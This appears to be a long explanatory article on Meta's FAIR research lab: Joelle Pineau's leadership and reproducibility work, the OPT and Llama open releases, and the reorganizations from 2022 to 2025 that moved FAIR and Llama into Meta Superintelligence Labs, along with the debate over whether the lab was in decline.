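# Meta's FAIR research lab: Joelle Pineau's leadership, the reorganizations and the 2025 layoffs

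## FAIR and Joelle Pineau's leadership, 2017 to 2025

Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) is the artificial intelligence laboratory that Facebook founded in December 2013 as Facebook AI Research. The company renamed itself Meta in 2021, and the lab kept its initials. For most of its first decade, FAIR's scientists published their findings and gave away much of their code. In February 2023 the lab produced Llama, a family of large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions), which Meta later handed to a product organization. Joelle Pineau, the computer scientist who led FAIR, left in May 2025. A month later Meta folded the lab into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which cut about 600 jobs that October. People inside and outside the company disagree about whether Meta weakened FAIR, returned it to long-term work, or was right to bring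 it closer to products.

### A lab for open research

Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of neural networks, announced the lab on 9 December 2013 and became its first director. In his post, he wrote of an "ambitious, long-term goal" of major advances in AI (quoted in Drobnis, *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, 2013). He kept a part-time position at the university. Pineau recalled in Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, travelled to NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, to recruit researchers.

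FAIR's mission was to advance AI through open research and to understand intelligence. Facebook said on the lab's fifth anniversary that open research meant publishing early and often, and releasing code, data sets and tools where possible. Scientists at the lab could also do exploratory research, chosen for what it might teach, with no product in mind. Meta (2023) counted the decision to center FAIR on exploratory research and open science among the most important it made when it set up the lab.

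It is less clear how FAIR chose which ideas to pursue. In her anniversary essay, Pineau wrote that researchers took calculated risks and relied on experience and intuition to pick the most promising hypotheses, and that hundreds of ideas failed for every breakthrough, but she described no formal procedure. These accounts come from the company on celebratory occasions, so the histories of particular projects are a better guide.

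PyTorch is a free software library for building and training neural networks. By Facebook's account, a handful of FAIR researchers began building it on top of an older library, Torch, and the company announced it at the start of 2017. Less than two years later, it was the second-fastest-growing open-source project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and Facebook had built it into products with billions of users.

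FAIR's researchers spent three years on a neural network for translation that could replace the statistical methods then in use. In their tests it ran nine times as fast as recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, and was at least as accurate. Facebook's switch to neural translation raised accuracy by 11 percent on average. In computer vision, a 2017 system called Mask R-CNN could pick out each object in a picture and trace its outline. Facebook used that work to generate descriptions of photos for people with impaired sight and to detect objectionable content.

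So FAIR always had some connection to the company's products. In these cases the research mostly came before the product, but FAISS, a library for finding similar items in very large collections, began as an internal project on matching user preferences.

### Who ran FAIR, and when

LeCun directed FAIR until January 2018. Facebook then hired Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, to run both FAIR and Applied Machine Learning, the group that built AI into Facebook's products. LeCun became chief AI scientist and kept control of FAIR's research direction, but he now reported to Pesenti. LeCun told Quartz that the company needed someone to oversee all its AI work and "have a connection with product". Facebook therefore wanted to tie research to products long before the upheavals of 2025. Lists of FAIR's directors usually put Pesenti after LeCun, which is a simplification because Pesenti ran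 the larger organization that included FAIR.

Accounts differ on Pineau's early role at FAIR and when she joined. heise online's *Head of AI research leaves Meta* calls her a founding member, and The Decoder's *Meta's top AI researcher Joëlle Pineau to depart amid rising political tensions* credits her with helping to establish the lab after she joined in 2017. Neither can be right, because FAIR opened in 2013. Pineau, a professor at McGill University in Montreal who works on planning and learning under uncertainty, wrote that she arrived in May 2017. Hemmadi (2025), in *Star Montreal AI researcher Pineau exiting Meta*, says Meta hired her in September 2017 to head its new FAIR lab in Montreal. She probably joined some months before the company launched the Montreal lab.

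Pineau next became co-managing director of FAIR, sharing the post with Antoine Bordes, who had joined in 2014. Elevate's *Joelle Pineau* lists her title without a date. According to AI-Pulse's *Antoine Bordes*, he spent nine years building the lab, the last three as co-managing director, which puts the start of his term at about 2020.

In June 2022 Pesenti left and Meta broke up its central AI organization. FAIR moved into Reality Labs Research, part of the division that develops virtual and augmented reality. Meta (2022) promised that the lab's mission and charter would not change, named Pineau, Bordes and LeCun as its leaders, and asked Pineau to head a second team that would assess AI progress across the company. Bordes then left for Helsing, a European defence company. Hemmadi dates Pineau's leadership of all of FAIR to March 2023, which matches the early 2023 date in *Meta’s AI research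 chief to exit, jolting US$65 billion investment drive*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post. Counted from then, her time as sole head lasted a little over two years.

Meta moved the lab again in 2024, this time into its product development organization, and Pineau began reporting to the chief product officer, Chris Cox. Within seven years, FAIR had reported to the chief technology officer, then to Pesenti, then to Reality Labs and then to the product organization.

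### Making results checkable

Before she ran the whole lab, Pineau was best known among researchers for pressing them to make their experiments repeatable. As reproducibility chair of NeurIPS in 2019, she helped introduce a reproducibility program. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports the program's results. It defines work as reproducible if repeating the experiment with the same data and analytical tools gives similar results.

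Results are often hard to reproduce even when the whole experiment runs on a computer, because the code is missing, the description is vague, or the authors reported only their best runs. An earlier attempt to replicate 255 papers succeeded for 63.5 percent of them. The rate was 85 percent when the original authors helped and 4 percent when they did not reply, though authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help.

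One of the program's three parts was a code policy. The conference expected researchers to supply code for accepted papers with new algorithms by the final version, but did not require it. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50 percent in 2018 to 74.4 percent in 2019. Company researchers, who could have cited trade secrecy, tended to withhold their code at first and supply it after acceptance. Reviewers reported code in 5,298 cases, looked at it in 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315.

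The second part was a checklist that authors had to complete when they submitted a paper and again when they delivered the final version. They reported, for instance, whether they had described the model clearly, explained how they ran the experiments and defined their error bars (marks on a graph that show how much a result varies). For 87 percent of papers, authors said they had clearly defined their measures and statistics, yet for 36 percent they judged that error bars did not apply to their results. Only 34 percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful in evaluating a paper.

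For the third part, volunteers from 73 institutions tried to reproduce 173 accepted papers. Many were students doing it as a course project.

Pineau and colleagues concede that they have no conclusive evidence that any of this improved the research. It is also unclear how much of the rise in shared code was due to the policy, because the field was already moving that way. At ICML, another large machine learning conference with its own code policy, 67 percent of accepted papers came with code in 2019. The figures do suggest that most authors, including those in industry, would share code when a conference asked them to, even with no penalty for refusing.

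The report also discusses the objection that some experiments need so much computing that almost nobody could repeat them, even with the code. Pineau and her co-authors answered that other groups had rebuilt two famous examples, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the language model BERT, within months. The objection soon became much more important, as far larger language models made that answer harder to rely on.

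### The case for open release, and against it

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. Releasing a model with open weights means publishing those numbers so that others can run and adapt it. In early 2022, few companies did this for their largest models. Outsiders could sometimes pay to query OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, but could not inspect its weights.

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) described Meta's alternative, a set of models whose largest, OPT-175B, had 175 billion parameters and roughly matched GPT-3. They argued that restricted access kept researchers from studying how such models work and held back progress on bias and toxic output. They also thought the whole research community, not a few companies, should define what counts as harm. Meta released the models of up to 66 billion parameters and offered the largest on request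 to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. It also released the code and a logbook of the training run, including its hardware failures and at least 35 manual restarts.

Pineau did not write the paper, but the announcement by Susan Zhang, a Meta research engineer, lists her among the advisers on responsible conduct. Pineau also became the release's public advocate. In WHYY's *As AI language skills grow, so do scientists’ concerns*, she complained that other developers kept announcing models "with very little transparency". Slator quoted her as saying of Meta's commitment to open science, "I wouldn't be here on any other terms." She wanted the field to expect models to be state of the art in responsibility as well as performance.

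Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that OPT-175B would produce harmful content, both by itself and through applications built on it. Meta's own tests gave her some support. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how strongly a model prefers stereotyped sentences, OPT-175B scored 69.5, worse than GPT-3's 67.2. Pineau could have cited the same numbers, since the argument for release was that outsiders need the model itself to study and reduce such faults.

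She replied that she had had countless conversations about the best way to release it. One result seems to be the rule that researchers had to apply for access to the largest model. That rule partly addresses Mitchell's worry, but anyone could still build on the smaller models.

BINUS University's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI* (2022) also reported doubts that many researchers would benefit at all. Meta had trained OPT-175B on 992 specialized chips, and even running a model of that size takes hardware that many university groups lack, so the smaller versions were more useful to them.

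Six months later, on 15 November 2022, Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model for writing scientific text. It withdrew the demonstration after three days because the model had produced racist and inaccurate material. This was the kind of harmful output that concerned Mitchell. The case was milder than the one she had in mind, though, because a company can switch off a demonstration but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

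In February 2023 Meta launched Llama, which Fortune (2023) described as newer and more advanced than OPT-175B. Writing for Meta that November, Pineau defended openness on slightly different grounds, arguing that a team that means to share its work holds itself to higher standards, and that Meta's own products become safer and more transparent as a result. According to heise online's summary, Zuckerberg reasoned that free models would create an ecosystem of outside developers from which Meta could profit. Both arguments supported openness in 2023, but Zuckerberg's gave Meta a reason to be open only as long as it was profitable.

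### The departure in 2025

Pineau announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave Meta on 30 May. An Associated Press article in Fortune, *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025), still presented Llama as the leading example of her open-source approach, though the model had by then moved to Meta's generative AI product organization.

In her farewell post, which TipRanks reprinted almost in full, Pineau wrote warmly about the company but said little about why she was leaving. She wrote that the world was changing, the race for AI was accelerating and Meta was preparing for "its next chapter", so "it is time to create space for others to pursue the work". She said she would take time to observe and reflect before a new adventure. She thanked four managers by name and credited the lab with dozens of projects that Meta's product teams now used.

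Meta did not immediately answer the Associated Press's request for comment, nor did it directly answer Hemmadi's question about who would replace Pineau. McKay, in *Joelle Pineau, Head of Meta's AI Research, Announces Departure*, reported that the company was looking for a successor. It chose Rob Fergus, who had helped found FAIR and had since spent five years at Google DeepMind, according to Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*.

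heise online remarked that the post did not make the reason for leaving entirely clear, which is fair. The Decoder set the exit against political polarization and a change of strategy at Meta, but that is a point about timing. The news reports of April 2025 document no motive beyond the one Pineau gave, even if some people at the lab took her exit as a sign of its decline.

In August 2025 Pineau became chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. She works there on AI agents for corporate customers and has kept her professorship at McGill.

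## Three views of what was happening to FAIR

Nine days after Pineau announced that she was leaving, Fortune published *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say* (2025), which shaped much of the later argument about her lab. Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees for the article and obtained written statements from LeCun, Pineau and the company. Some of the former staff thought FAIR was in decline. LeCun thought it was returning to long-term research. Others thought Meta was right to put products first, even if FAIR disappeared as a result.

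Some of the seven asked for anonymity because they weren't authorized to speak about their former employer, but Goldman does not say how many. The article names two former employees, William Falcon and Erik Meijer, and neither opposed the change. Both are probably among the seven, in which case the complaints came from at most five people, all unnamed.

Four of them had also left before January 2024, when Meta put FAIR and GenAI, its product organization for generative AI, into one group. Falcon did part of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, Meta laid off Meijer's team in 2022, and two unnamed researchers left in 2021 and 2023. They presumably relied on former colleagues for later events. The accounts of seven people who had left also can't show what most of the about 1,000 people then at FAIR thought. They are more useful on how researchers once chose their projects, which the seven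 had seen for themselves.

### The case that FAIR was in decline

One former employee described FAIR as "dying a slow death", and other former members of the lab told Goldman much the same. They said Meta had steadily moved resources from exploratory research to GenAI's products, and that FAIR got less compute than the teams working on generative AI. Meta would neither confirm nor deny this. The researcher who left in 2023 thought Zuckerberg "clearly values GenAI over FAIR at this point".

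The researcher who left in 2021 gave the most concrete account of what had changed. At the old FAIR, he said, "you could pitch a project to your manager and just do it", whether it was in robotics, computer vision or speech recognition. Generative AI was just one of many fields. If he was right about what made FAIR special, the lab could decline while keeping its name and most of its staff, because its researchers would no longer choose their own projects.

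However, the same man weakened the case against Meta by saying that the change was "happening industrywide" and that Microsoft and Google were also pushing people into generative AI. Perhaps FAIR was simply following the field to the most promising work. Those who saw a decline could reply that FAIR still lost its freedom, even if an industry trend was the cause. That seems right, but the trend makes Zuckerberg's preferences a smaller part of the explanation.

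LeCun's objection is harder to answer. He argued that FAIR could lose Llama without losing exploratory research. By 2025 Llama was a product line with releases to prepare, and researchers who no longer had to work on it might have had more time for open questions.

### The case that FAIR was refocusing

LeCun, who was leading FAIR while Meta looked for Pineau's successor, told Goldman by email that "this is most definitely not the death of FAIR" and called it "more like a new beginning". Since GenAI now built the products, FAIR could return to what he calls advanced machine intelligence (AMI). Pineau said in her statement that support for exploratory research remained strong, and Meta said its commitment to FAIR had not changed. When Fergus took over in May, LeCun wrote on X that the lab was now prioritizing AMI, according to Blockchain News' *Rob Fergus Appointed as Head of Meta FAIR*.

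AMI is LeCun's alternative to "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, the usual name for a system that can do most of the mental work a person can. He thinks that name is misleading because human intelligence is quite specialized. In a February 2025 talk, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said AMI systems would need to learn how the world works from sensory input such as video, keep a lasting memory, reason, and plan actions to reach an objective. They would also need to be controllable and safe by design, whereas developers of language models try to achieve this by fine-tuning, a further round of training.

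The goal of AMI predated Pineau's departure, so LeCun did not invent it to explain her departure away. LeCun (2024) presented requirements for AMI in slides for a talk at Harvard in March of that year, and heise online reported that Pineau described FAIR's progress towards it in February 2025. But if FAIR was already pursuing AMI, the "new beginning" was less of a change.

### Why LeCun doubted language models

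If language models could reach human-level intelligence, GenAI had Meta's most important AI research and FAIR had been left with the rest, but if they could not, FAIR was working on what would come next. The Next Web (2024) quoted LeCun as calling a language model "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he later stressed that he found such models useful and meant only that they were a dead end for that purpose.

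LeCun explained his reasons at length on the Big Technology Podcast in spring 2025, including a calculation about data. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three bytes each, that is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read at 12 hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves together carry 2 million bytes a second, the child has also taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. Babies learn about gravity and that hidden objects still exist from about a tenth of that. LeCun concluded that text alone is too poor a source for human-level intelligence.

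These numbers are very rough. In 2024 LeCun estimated that a four-year-old had seen 50 times as much data as the largest models, and put the reading time at 100,000 years. His figure for reading time has since grown fourfold, but that explains only a small part of the difference, so he seems to have also lowered his estimate of what the child sees. Counting bytes also treats every second of sight as new information, though one second of looking at a wall is much like the next. Still, children plainly learn a lot of physics without reading about it.

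LeCun also argued that language models retrieve existing answers and cannot solve new problems. He described reasoning as a search through possible solutions for one that meets the conditions. Language models have no built-in search, so developers add one by having the model write many answers and a separate system choose among them. He compared this to writing a program by generating instructions more or less at random and then checking which version works. People can often reason without words. For example, they can imagine turning a cube by 90 degrees and see that it looks the same.

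LeCun's own approach, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), starts from a difference between text and video. A language model predicts the next token by assigning a probability to each of about 100,000 candidates, but nobody knows a useful way to do this for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun had worked on video prediction for almost 20 years, and he said that a big FAIR project to reconstruct missing parts of images had produced only middling results.

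JEPA avoids the problem by predicting a summary of the video instead of the picture. One network converts the complete video into a representation, a set of numbers that captures its content. An identical network does the same for a copy with a large part hidden. A third network, the predictor, learns to predict the complete video's representation from the copy's. The system can therefore leave out unpredictable details. If someone stands a pen on its end and lets go, the system can represent that the pen will fall without representing the direction.

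LeCun described a test in which a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen comes down. The system's prediction error rises sharply at impossible events like this, which suggests that it has learned something about how objects behave. V-JEPA 2, a version published in June 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It could then plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, without any training data from those laboratories. This result is evidence for LeCun's approach, but it is still far from the general planning he wants.

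The claim that language models cannot solve new problems has since proved wrong, at least in mathematics. By August 2026, as the mathematician Collas (2026) wrote, they had begun refuting long-standing conjectures and solving long-open problems for a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens. LeCun now accepts that they excel at mathematics and programming, which he says involve predictable sequences. But he still thinks the physical world is much harder to predict, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report on a talk in Seoul. Results in mathematics do not settle that part of his argument, which he supported by pointing out that a teenager can learn to drive in hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

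Even if LeCun was right about the science, Meta might not have given FAIR the resources to pursue it. He could not promise those resources himself because, apart from his temporary role, he had nobody reporting to him. "I don't run any organization," he said. Meta's assurances also had a commercial purpose. The company told Goldman that FAIR's long-term research "will ultimately allow us to build our best products". LeCun could reply that this was no threat, since FAIR's research had always contributed to products eventually and a company can seek profit and still be patient.

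Focusing the lab on AMI also conflicts somewhat with the freedom that former staff missed. AMI is broad and includes vision, robotics, memory and planning, but a researcher with an unrelated idea might find it no easier to pursue under LeCun's plan than under a product manager.

### The case for putting products first

William Falcon, who now runs the software company Lightning AI, fondly remembered FAIR as a place where researchers could do a professor's work with far more compute and much better pay. But he called this a "honeymoon period" and considered Meta's return to building products a "natural evolution".

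Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer and researcher, went further. He had never liked research divisions inside companies such as Meta. He said companies that wanted fundamental research should give universities money "with no strings attached". Their own labs, he said, should work closely with product teams so that each learned from the other. He thought it would be "great if FAIR disappears" and Meta concentrated on fewer projects.

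Meta had made a milder version of this argument in 2022, when it moved FAIR into Reality Labs. According to The Decoder, the company said the old central organization had not integrated AI deeply enough with Meta's other projects. LeCun saw a similar problem from the lab's side. According to Video Highlight's outline of an interview with him, *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, he described how FAIR became isolated within Meta and the wider company failed to pursue its ideas. LeCun's account supports Meijer's wish for closer ties, but not his wish to abolish the lab.

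FAIR's history is the best argument against Meijer. The lab worked on neural translation for three years before Facebook adopted it, and it developed the first Llama before Meta had a GenAI organization to take it over. A product team with a deadline might not have started either project. Universities could not easily have replaced FAIR, because few can afford the compute that Falcon remembered. Meijer could answer that these are the successes people remember, and that a lab closer to products might have had others. His proposal also has two parts, closing the lab and funding universities, and a company that did only the first would support less fundamental research.

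### A cycle, and the example of Google

One of the former FAIR researchers Goldman interviewed agreed that products now came first, but did not expect this to last. "It's a cycle," he said. He thought companies were in a period of exploitation, when they use what they already know, and that exploration would return "very soon". He said companies kept their exploratory teams for this reason, and thought it was probably a perfect time for FAIR to start afresh.

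This view is more hopeful than Falcon's and depends less on LeCun's science. Its weak point is that the experienced researchers may leave before exploration returns, and the company would then have to build a new lab, even if it had kept the FAIR name.

Google made a similar change in 2023, a year before Meta, when it merged its two AI research labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Kahn (2024) explained in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* that Google wanted to build more capable models and turn them into products faster, because OpenAI and Microsoft had got ahead of it. Meta had much the same reason for combining FAIR with GenAI, and Zuckerberg also hoped that a more ambitious goal would attract researchers. Goldman reported that the merged Google lab now concentrated more on producing Gemini models than on foundational research.

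The comparison supports the researcher who thought the whole industry was changing, as well as Falcon's belief that the change was natural. But Google merged two research labs, neither of which had been directly responsible for products, while Meta merged a research lab with a product group. Google's researchers gave up some of their freedom and worked on the company's main model. FAIR's researchers lost the main model, and LeCun and his former colleagues disagreed about whether those researchers kept their freedom in return.

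### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement is partly about whether FAIR kept the people, compute and freedom that its mission required. Departures are stronger evidence that it lost the people it needed if they come from across the lab and Meta does not replace those who leave. The departures of Llama's authors, for example, are weak evidence of losses in vision or robotics. The best evidence on compute would be FAIR's share of Meta's chips over several years, which the company does not disclose. Useful evidence on freedom would include who approved new projects and how many had no connection to a product.

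It was also uncertain whether Meta would keep paying for work with no product in sight. LeCun told the podcast that his approach might become practical in three to five years, while Fortune (2025) later reported that he had spoken of about a decade. Meta's direction could change sooner. Pesenti had dismissed AGI as "technobabble" while he ran the company's AI work, but in January 2024, less than two years after he left, Zuckerberg made general intelligence the company's goal. In June 2025, as Zuckerberg prepared a separate superintelligence lab, *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025) noted that FAIR had never claimed to pursue superintelligence. Promises of support are therefore weak evidence of Meta's commitment to FAIR. Stronger evidence would be Meta protecting FAIR's budget when a product failed or the company needed to save money.

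Meta's treatment of FAIR alone cannot show whether a company lab is the right place for such research. That would require comparing what company labs, universities and start-ups achieve with similar people and money, and how often their ideas reach products. Meijer considered only companies and universities, but investors are now funding a test of start-ups too. Brown University (2026) reported that AMI Labs, which LeCun has since founded, had raised more than $1 billion.

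## How Llama and FAIR's independence passed to other teams

Meta reorganized its AI teams six times between June 2022 and August 2025. Three of those changes put FAIR under a new executive. Llama also moved three times, from FAIR to GenAI, then to a group called AGI Foundations, and finally to TBD Lab, a small team that trains Meta's largest models. Llama left FAIR months before the lab itself moved into the product organization.

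| Date | What Meta did | Executive over FAIR | Team in charge of Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Broke up its central AI organization | Andrew Bosworth | None yet |
| February 2023 | Created GenAI | Andrew Bosworth | FAIR, then GenAI |
| January 2024 | Moved FAIR into the product organization | Chris Cox | GenAI |
| May 2025 | Split its generative AI work between two groups | Chris Cox | AGI Foundations |
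| June 2025 | Combined its AI teams in Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) | Alexandr Wang | AGI Foundations |
| August 2025 | Divided MSL into four teams | Alexandr Wang | TBD Lab |

### Into Reality Labs, 2022

Jérôme Pesenti planned the June 2022 breakup of the central AI organization he ran because he thought centralization kept AI too far from the products. The team that improved recommendations and advertising, for example, moved to product engineering, and the Responsible AI team joined the Social Impact group. Meta required the product groups to keep advancing the technology as well as maintain existing systems. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) described the aim as getting AI used throughout the company.

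FAIR served no single product. Meta moved it into the research arm of Reality Labs, the virtual and augmented reality division, under chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth. Goldman wrote that the move prompted many FAIR researchers to leave, but gave no number.

Zuckerberg later told Heath, in an interview published as *Inside Meta’s big AI reorg*, that FAIR had "operated pretty independently" within Reality Labs. He didn't think its leaders had attended Bosworth's staff meetings, and he doubted that they would have called themselves part of Reality Labs. Zuckerberg was defending the next reorganization at the time, so he had a reason to play down what it would change. But Llama, FAIR's best-known project of that period, had little to do with headsets, which supports his account. The 2022 move probably reduced the lab's freedom less than it reduced its close contact with the product teams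 that had worked beside it.

### From Llama to Llama 2

In the first Llama paper, *LLaMA* (2023), Touvron, Lavril and twelve colleagues wrote that they wanted models that were cheap to run. Earlier researchers had calculated the best model size for a given training budget. But a developer trains a model once and then pays for computing every time someone uses it, so a smaller model trained for longer can cost less overall. The Llama model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most tests and could run on a single graphics chip.

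Meta released Llama on Friday, 24 February 2023, and the following Monday Zuckerberg announced GenAI, a group meant to "turbocharge" the company's work on generative AI. Its head, Ahmad Al-Dahle, reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and it began with dozens of employees from teams across the company, according to Fortune (2023). Meta had been slower than Microsoft and Google to put generative AI into products, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023). Researchers with longer-term projects would stay outside GenAI and keep publishing. FAIR therefore stayed under Bosworth and officially kept its mission.

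Reports disagree about who made Llama 2, which Meta released that July. Goldman credits Pineau and FAIR, while Kahn credits GenAI. The paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) suggests that both are partly right. It lists 68 authors, with the affiliation "GenAI, Meta". Six of them had also co-written the first Llama paper, and two of those six, Hugo Touvron and Naman Goyal, were among the seven science and engineering leaders. The paper thanks four other members of the original team for helping to "get this work started", and Al-Dahle and his colleague Manohar Paluri for their leadership. Pineau appears only in a list of early reviewers.

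It seems that FAIR researchers started Llama 2 and GenAI finished it. The transfer must have been well under way by July 2023, although in Goldman's account GenAI took over only after Llama 2. Not all the new staff came from the original Llama team. Eight of the nine researchers credited on Galactica, a science model that Meta withdrew, also worked on Llama 2.

The work had also changed. Meta had offered the first Llama to researchers, but it allowed commercial use of Llama 2 and added a version for conversation. The team trained that version further on people's judgments of its answers, which took a lot of computing and many paid annotators. A large internal group tried to provoke harmful answers, and Meta held back one of the four sizes because it had not had enough time for this testing. Lawyers, marketers and staff who dealt with partner companies helped with the release. Much of this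 was product work, which an exploratory lab had little reason to want. The transfer of Llama is therefore weaker evidence of FAIR's decline than it first appears, if FAIR kept the people and chips it needed for other research.

### Why Llama's first authors left

The first Llama paper had 14 authors, and more than half of them had left Meta within six months, according to Goldman. Two of them founded Mistral AI, a French competitor to Meta, and Armand Joulin, a research director at FAIR, went to Apple.

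Why they left is much less certain than how many did. Goldman cites a September 2023 report in The Information, a technology news site, that many of them left after a fight over compute with another Meta research team, which was building a rival model that the company later abandoned. If this is correct, the first serious dispute over Llama's compute was between researchers. Losing most of the team behind the model that succeeded suggests that Meta managed its research badly, but it does not show that product teams were taking chips from FAIR.

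The authors had left by about August 2023, so FAIR's move into the product organization the following January cannot have driven them out. The creation of GenAI might have, since they could see their project leaving the lab. They also had good reasons to leave that had nothing to do with how Meta treated them, as Mistral's $6 billion valuation by April 2025 illustrates.

### Under the chief product officer, 2024

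In January 2024, Pineau and LeCun began reporting to Cox, who already oversaw GenAI, instead of to Bosworth. Cox told employees that bringing the two teams closer would produce "a more coherent AI research portfolio and roadmap", with Llama as the main means of progress towards AGI. Zuckerberg told Heath that the three executives had been discussing how to align their research plans when Bosworth suggested that Cox handle the coordination. "I don't really think this will feel that different," Zuckerberg said.

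FAIR and GenAI now had the same boss, but each kept its own leader, and in April 2025 Meta still referred to them as two teams. VentureBeat's description of Meta bringing the teams "closer together" is therefore more accurate than Kahn's description of the change as a merger.

A former FAIR leader nevertheless described the change to Goldman as a "blow", and Cox's note helps to explain why. If Llama was Meta's main route to AGI, FAIR's ideas would matter most when they improved Llama, which FAIR no longer controlled. A team under Paluri at GenAI ran it by then. LeCun considered models like Llama a dead end, but he now worked for an executive whose plan depended on them.

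Cox also wanted a consistent process for handling legal, policy and brand questions about new research. This could slow down a lab that had promised to publish early and often, but his note set no rules about publishing. It is at most a sign that Meta wanted more oversight of what its researchers produced.

### Compute and departures after the move

Former employees say FAIR got less compute than the generative AI teams, which is plausible, but no published figures confirm or refute it. Meta's refusal to discuss it is weak evidence either way, because a company would have commercial reasons to keep such figures private whichever team got more.

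Meta's total supply of chips grew quickly. In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced plans for Meta to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and computing power equal to 600,000 H100s when its other chips were counted. The company's capital spending was $28 billion in 2023, and it planned to spend $64 billion to $72 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). FAIR's share of the chips could therefore have fallen a long way while its researchers still had more than before.

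Large language models also need an unusual amount of computing power at once. Training the biggest version of the first Llama used 2,048 chips for about 21 days, or roughly 1 million chip-hours. The biggest Llama 2 model took 1.7 million on the same type of chip, and the whole Llama 2 family took 3.3 million. GenAI would have needed more compute than a lab with many smaller projects even if Zuckerberg had valued the two equally.

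Being unable to test its ideas at a useful scale would have hurt FAIR. V-JEPA 2 doesn't seem to have had that problem, given how much video the lab trained it on, but it was central to LeCun's own program. A researcher with a less favored idea may have had a much harder time getting chips, which is closer to what the former employees described.

Goldman reported that at least eight top researchers had left in the year to April 2025. That is under 1 percent of the lab, though losing a few leading scientists can end a line of research. She gave no figure for earlier years or for other companies' labs, so it is hard to tell whether eight was unusual.

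GenAI was losing senior people as well. Fortune (2024) reported that Abhishek Das, a research scientist at FAIR, and Devi Parikh, a senior director of generative AI, had left that spring. Das called his time at FAIR one of his "most cherished career journeys" and said he wanted to build something new. Parikh said she was nervous about giving up such a good job, and neither complained of neglect. If people were leaving FAIR mainly because Meta preferred GenAI, Meta should have found it easier to keep GenAI's leaders. Competition from start-ups and other AI companies probably explains a good part of the departures from both groups.

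### Llama 4 and the creation of MSL

GenAI released Llama 4 in April 2025. Researchers outside Meta complained that the release was rushed and suspected that the company had made the models' test results look better than they were. Meta repeatedly delayed the largest version, Behemoth. Meta also had no reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, while OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek all had one.

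FAIR had not led this work, but the response soon affected the lab. On 27 May Cox divided Meta's generative AI work between a products team and AGI Foundations, which took charge of Llama. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that he wanted each group to have "more ownership" and to depend less on the others. Sixteen months earlier, he had justified moving FAIR by citing the need for closer coordination. FAIR remained separate but lost a team working on multimedia to AGI Foundations. Nobody lost their job in the reorganization. Though small, this transfer is firmer evidence that Meta moved resources from FAIR to its main models than the former employees' general statements are.

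Rob Fergus, an experienced researcher who knew the lab, had replaced Pineau as head of FAIR that same month, but the structure he joined lasted about five weeks.

On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a memo printed by Fortune, he wrote that it would include "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams", plus a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang would lead the division as chief AI officer. Wang had co-founded and run Scale AI, which labels data for training AI systems. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale as part of the deal to hire him. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, would run products and applied research.

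Zuckerberg's stated reason was that superintelligence was "coming into sight". He wanted Meta to reach the frontier of AI "in the next year or so". He did not mention Llama 4's reception, but that was very likely part of the reason. Meta would continue work on Llama 4.1 and 4.2 while a small group began separate research on the new models. Zuckerberg listed 11 recruits from other companies and said he would ask several people already working on AI at Meta to join them.

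Zuckerberg's memo mentions FAIR only once, in the list of teams, and does not discuss exploratory research. This suggests that FAIR was not his reason for setting up the division. It doesn't prove that he had turned against exploratory research, since he was announcing a plan for new models and introducing the people who would build them.

Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Zuckerberg and Wang described on a podcast in October 2026 how MSL had grown out of a single phone call. Meta's chief financial officer had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The size of the investment also gave the company a strong incentive to put its best people and most of its chips into the new models. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, pointed to another risk. Wang was not a computer scientist,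 and Meta's many AI researchers might not welcome him as their leader.

### FAIR as one of four teams, August 2025

LeCun said in July that FAIR's mission was unchanged. In August Wang reorganized MSL again, the third change to Meta's AI teams in three months. He told employees that the division had to organize around research, products and infrastructure. In an email that Fortune (2025) quoted, he acknowledged that reorganizations can be disruptive but said this one would let Meta reach superintelligence "with more velocity over the long term".

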